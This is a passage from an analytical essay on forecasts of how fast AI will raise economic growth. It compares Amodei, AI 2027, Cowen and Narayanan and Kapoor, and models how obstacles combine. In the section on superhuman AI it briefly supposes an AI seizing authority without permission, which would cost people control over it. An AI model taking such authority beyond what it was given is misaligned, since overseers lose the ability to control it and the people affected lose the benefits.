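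His main reason is that much of the progress in biology comes from a fairly small number of discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that a few very talented researchers make many of them. More talent should then produce more discoveries. He expects progress to speed up tenfold rather than a hundredfold because cells and animals would still take as long to grow.

Clinical trials are the hardest part of this forecast to believe, because the nine years of testing and review for a typical drug would take up nearly all the time Amodei allows. He argues that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. He has a point, since doubling a drug's effect in a standard trial reduces the number of patients needed to a quarter. But a stronger drug would not necessarily shorten a trial like rentosertib's, which follows each patient for a year. Amodei also suggests that people might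 live to 150, which nobody could confirm within a decade.

His forecast is therefore much more plausible for discoveries than for treatments that patients can get. He also runs a company that sells AI, so he benefits if people expect a lot from it.

### Superhuman AI and slow institutions

AI 2027 argues that the case for a transition lasting decades applies to the wrong kind of AI. It argues that AI far better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering could get around slow institutions instead of waiting for them to change, and could improve itself inside a laboratory before any outside company had adopted it. In its scenario, governments afraid of losing a race suspend ordinary rules in special economic zones, where AI directs workers to build robot factories.

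Governments have done something like this in wartime. Ford broke ground on a bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941. The American government paid for it and was eager to buy every aircraft, but the factory did not reach its target of one bomber an hour until 1944. Even when a government removes most of the legal and financial obstacles, construction, hiring and learning may still take years. A superhuman manager would presumably have been faster, but nobody knows by how much.

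People would also have to give the AI the authority to do all this. If the AI took that authority without permission, people would have lost control of it and would have little reason to expect the benefits to go to them.

### Cowen on human bottlenecks

The economist Tyler Cowen is a useful test of Cunningham's claim because he called OpenAI's o3 model artificial general intelligence when it came out in April 2025, yet expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual economic growth. After 40 years this would make people about 22% richer than they would be without it, but hardly anyone would notice the difference in a single year.

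Cowen considers human institutions the main constraint. Government, health care, education and charities make up a large part of the economy, and many of them face little pressure to change. Because of Baumol's cost disease, they also account for a growing share of spending. As that share grows, additional intelligence achieves less and less, because a lack of intelligence is not what holds these institutions back.

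The figure of half a percentage point is a judgement rather than a model result, but it happens to match the survey, in which the median economist forecasts 2.5% growth overall and 2.0% in the slow scenario. The estimate is sensible for the next ten years but harder to defend for the next 40, because in that time new schools and clinics built around AI could take students and patients from the old ones, at least where the law allows it.

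### What the opposing authors agree on

In late 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several AI 2027 authors published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They use "strong AGI" to mean roughly the kind of AI that appears late in the AI 2027 scenario. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it soon. They all expect AI to be at least as important as the internet and accept that strong AGI may not arrive this decade.

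Much of their remaining disagreement is therefore about whether and when such AI will exist, which is consistent with Cunningham's findings. This does not explain the views of Cowen or most of the surveyed economists, who expect modest growth even from AI that can do nearly everything.

The statement also means that weak productivity figures today are poor evidence against AI 2027, which predicts ordinary, gradual diffusion until AI becomes much more capable. High benchmark scores are equally poor evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, because both sides expect AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks soon and think it may still fail at mundane tasks afterwards.

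### Three ways to combine obstacles

Forecasters who agree on the size of every obstacle can still get very different results if they combine the obstacles differently. Suppose a fast-transition model predicts that AI will add 10 percentage points to a baseline growth rate of 2%. Suppose also that, acting alone, tasks AI cannot do would remove 40% of the extra growth, slow reorganisation 30%, and slow construction 20%.

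Suppose a fast-transition model predicts 10 percentage points of extra growth, and three obstacles would separately remove 40%, 30% and 20% of it. Adding the losses removes 90% of the extra growth and leaves 1 point. Multiplying applies each loss to what the others leave, which leaves about 3.4 points (10 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8). If only the most restrictive obstacle limits growth at any one time, 6 points remain.

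| How the obstacles combine | Extra growth | Size of the economy after 20 years | Extra growth if firms reorganise at once | Extra growth if AI halves every obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses add up | 1.0 points | 1.8 times today's | 4.0 points | 5.5 points |
| Losses multiply | 3.4 points | 2.8 times | 4.8 points | 6.1 points |
| Only the tightest binds | 6.0 points | 4.7 times | 6.0 points | 8.0 points |

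These figures are invented, but all three methods occur in practice. The stages of drug development follow one another, so their durations add up and their success rates multiply. For a data centre that needs both a permit and a gas turbine, only the slower of the two may matter.

The choice of method also affects how convincing an argument is. Someone who lists ten obstacles and subtracts a little for each will predict almost no gain, even if most of them would occur at the same time and only one would matter. Showing that AI can solve one obstacle may not establish any gain either, if a different obstacle limits growth more. In the table, instant reorganisation quadruples the extra growth when losses add up but has no effect when only the most limiting obstacle matters.

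Cowen and the weak-link models come closest to the last row, but they put the tightest obstacle far above 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor describe stages that largely follow one another, so the delays mostly add up. AI 2027 predicts that AI will shrink all the obstacles together, as in the last column, where the choice of method matters much less. Most survey respondents did not say how they combined obstacles. One superforecaster started from a baseline of about 2% and added 1, 1.5 or 3 percentage points for AI, depending on the scenario.

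No single method suits the whole economy. Multiplying the obstacles' effects together is a reasonable default when nobody knows how the obstacles interact, but it is too pessimistic where work can go on in parallel and too optimistic where every step must wait for the previous one.

### Observations that would separate the forecasts

The next table lists events to expect if each position is correct. Most entries are inferences from the arguments for each position, not published forecasts.

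| What to observe | Narayanan, Kapoor and Cowen | Amodei | AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress after AI takes over most research work | Little lasting acceleration | Some acceleration | Several times faster within months |
| Highly effective drugs entering trials | A gradual rise | A several-fold rise within a few years of powerful AI | A several-fold rise, with governments waiving rules |
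| Productivity in health care and education | Far behind software for decades | Catches up in medicine first | Catches up within a few years |
| Time to build a factory | Much the same | Somewhat shorter | Far shorter, at least in special zones |

The pace of AI research should provide the earliest evidence of how fast the transition will be, because laboratories do not have to wait for hospitals or builders. Anthropic's report that it had found no sustained doubling of its own pace is mild evidence for a slower transition, but AI led only about a quarter of the company's research at the time. If AI led nearly all of it and progress still did not speed up, that would be strong evidence against the AI 2027 argument.

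In medicine, the number of drugs entering trials will be better evidence in the first few years than the number of approvals, which will reflect discoveries made before powerful AI. If many excellent drugs entered trials but approvals had still risen only slowly after ten years, Amodei would have correctly predicted faster discovery but overestimated what it would achieve.

The survey also provides a test of diffusion that does not depend on superhuman AI. The median economist expected people to use generative AI in about 10% of American working hours at the start of 2030, or 24% if AI progressed rapidly. Estimates for late 2024 varied widely but centred on about 3.4%, and the figure a year later was just under 6%. If it kept rising at that pace, it would reach 10% around mid-2027, well ahead of the forecast.

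If people took up AI faster than economists expected, that would not show that economists had also underestimated its effect on growth. If the share of working hours in which people use AI rose to a quarter and productivity hardly moved, slow uptake would no longer be a good explanation for the small gains. More likely explanations would be weak links, meaning tasks that AI does not speed up and that limit total output, or the effort of checking AI's work. If productivity rose sharply in the firms that used AI most, and other firms caught up within two or three years, the case that the benefits will take decades to arrive would be much weaker.
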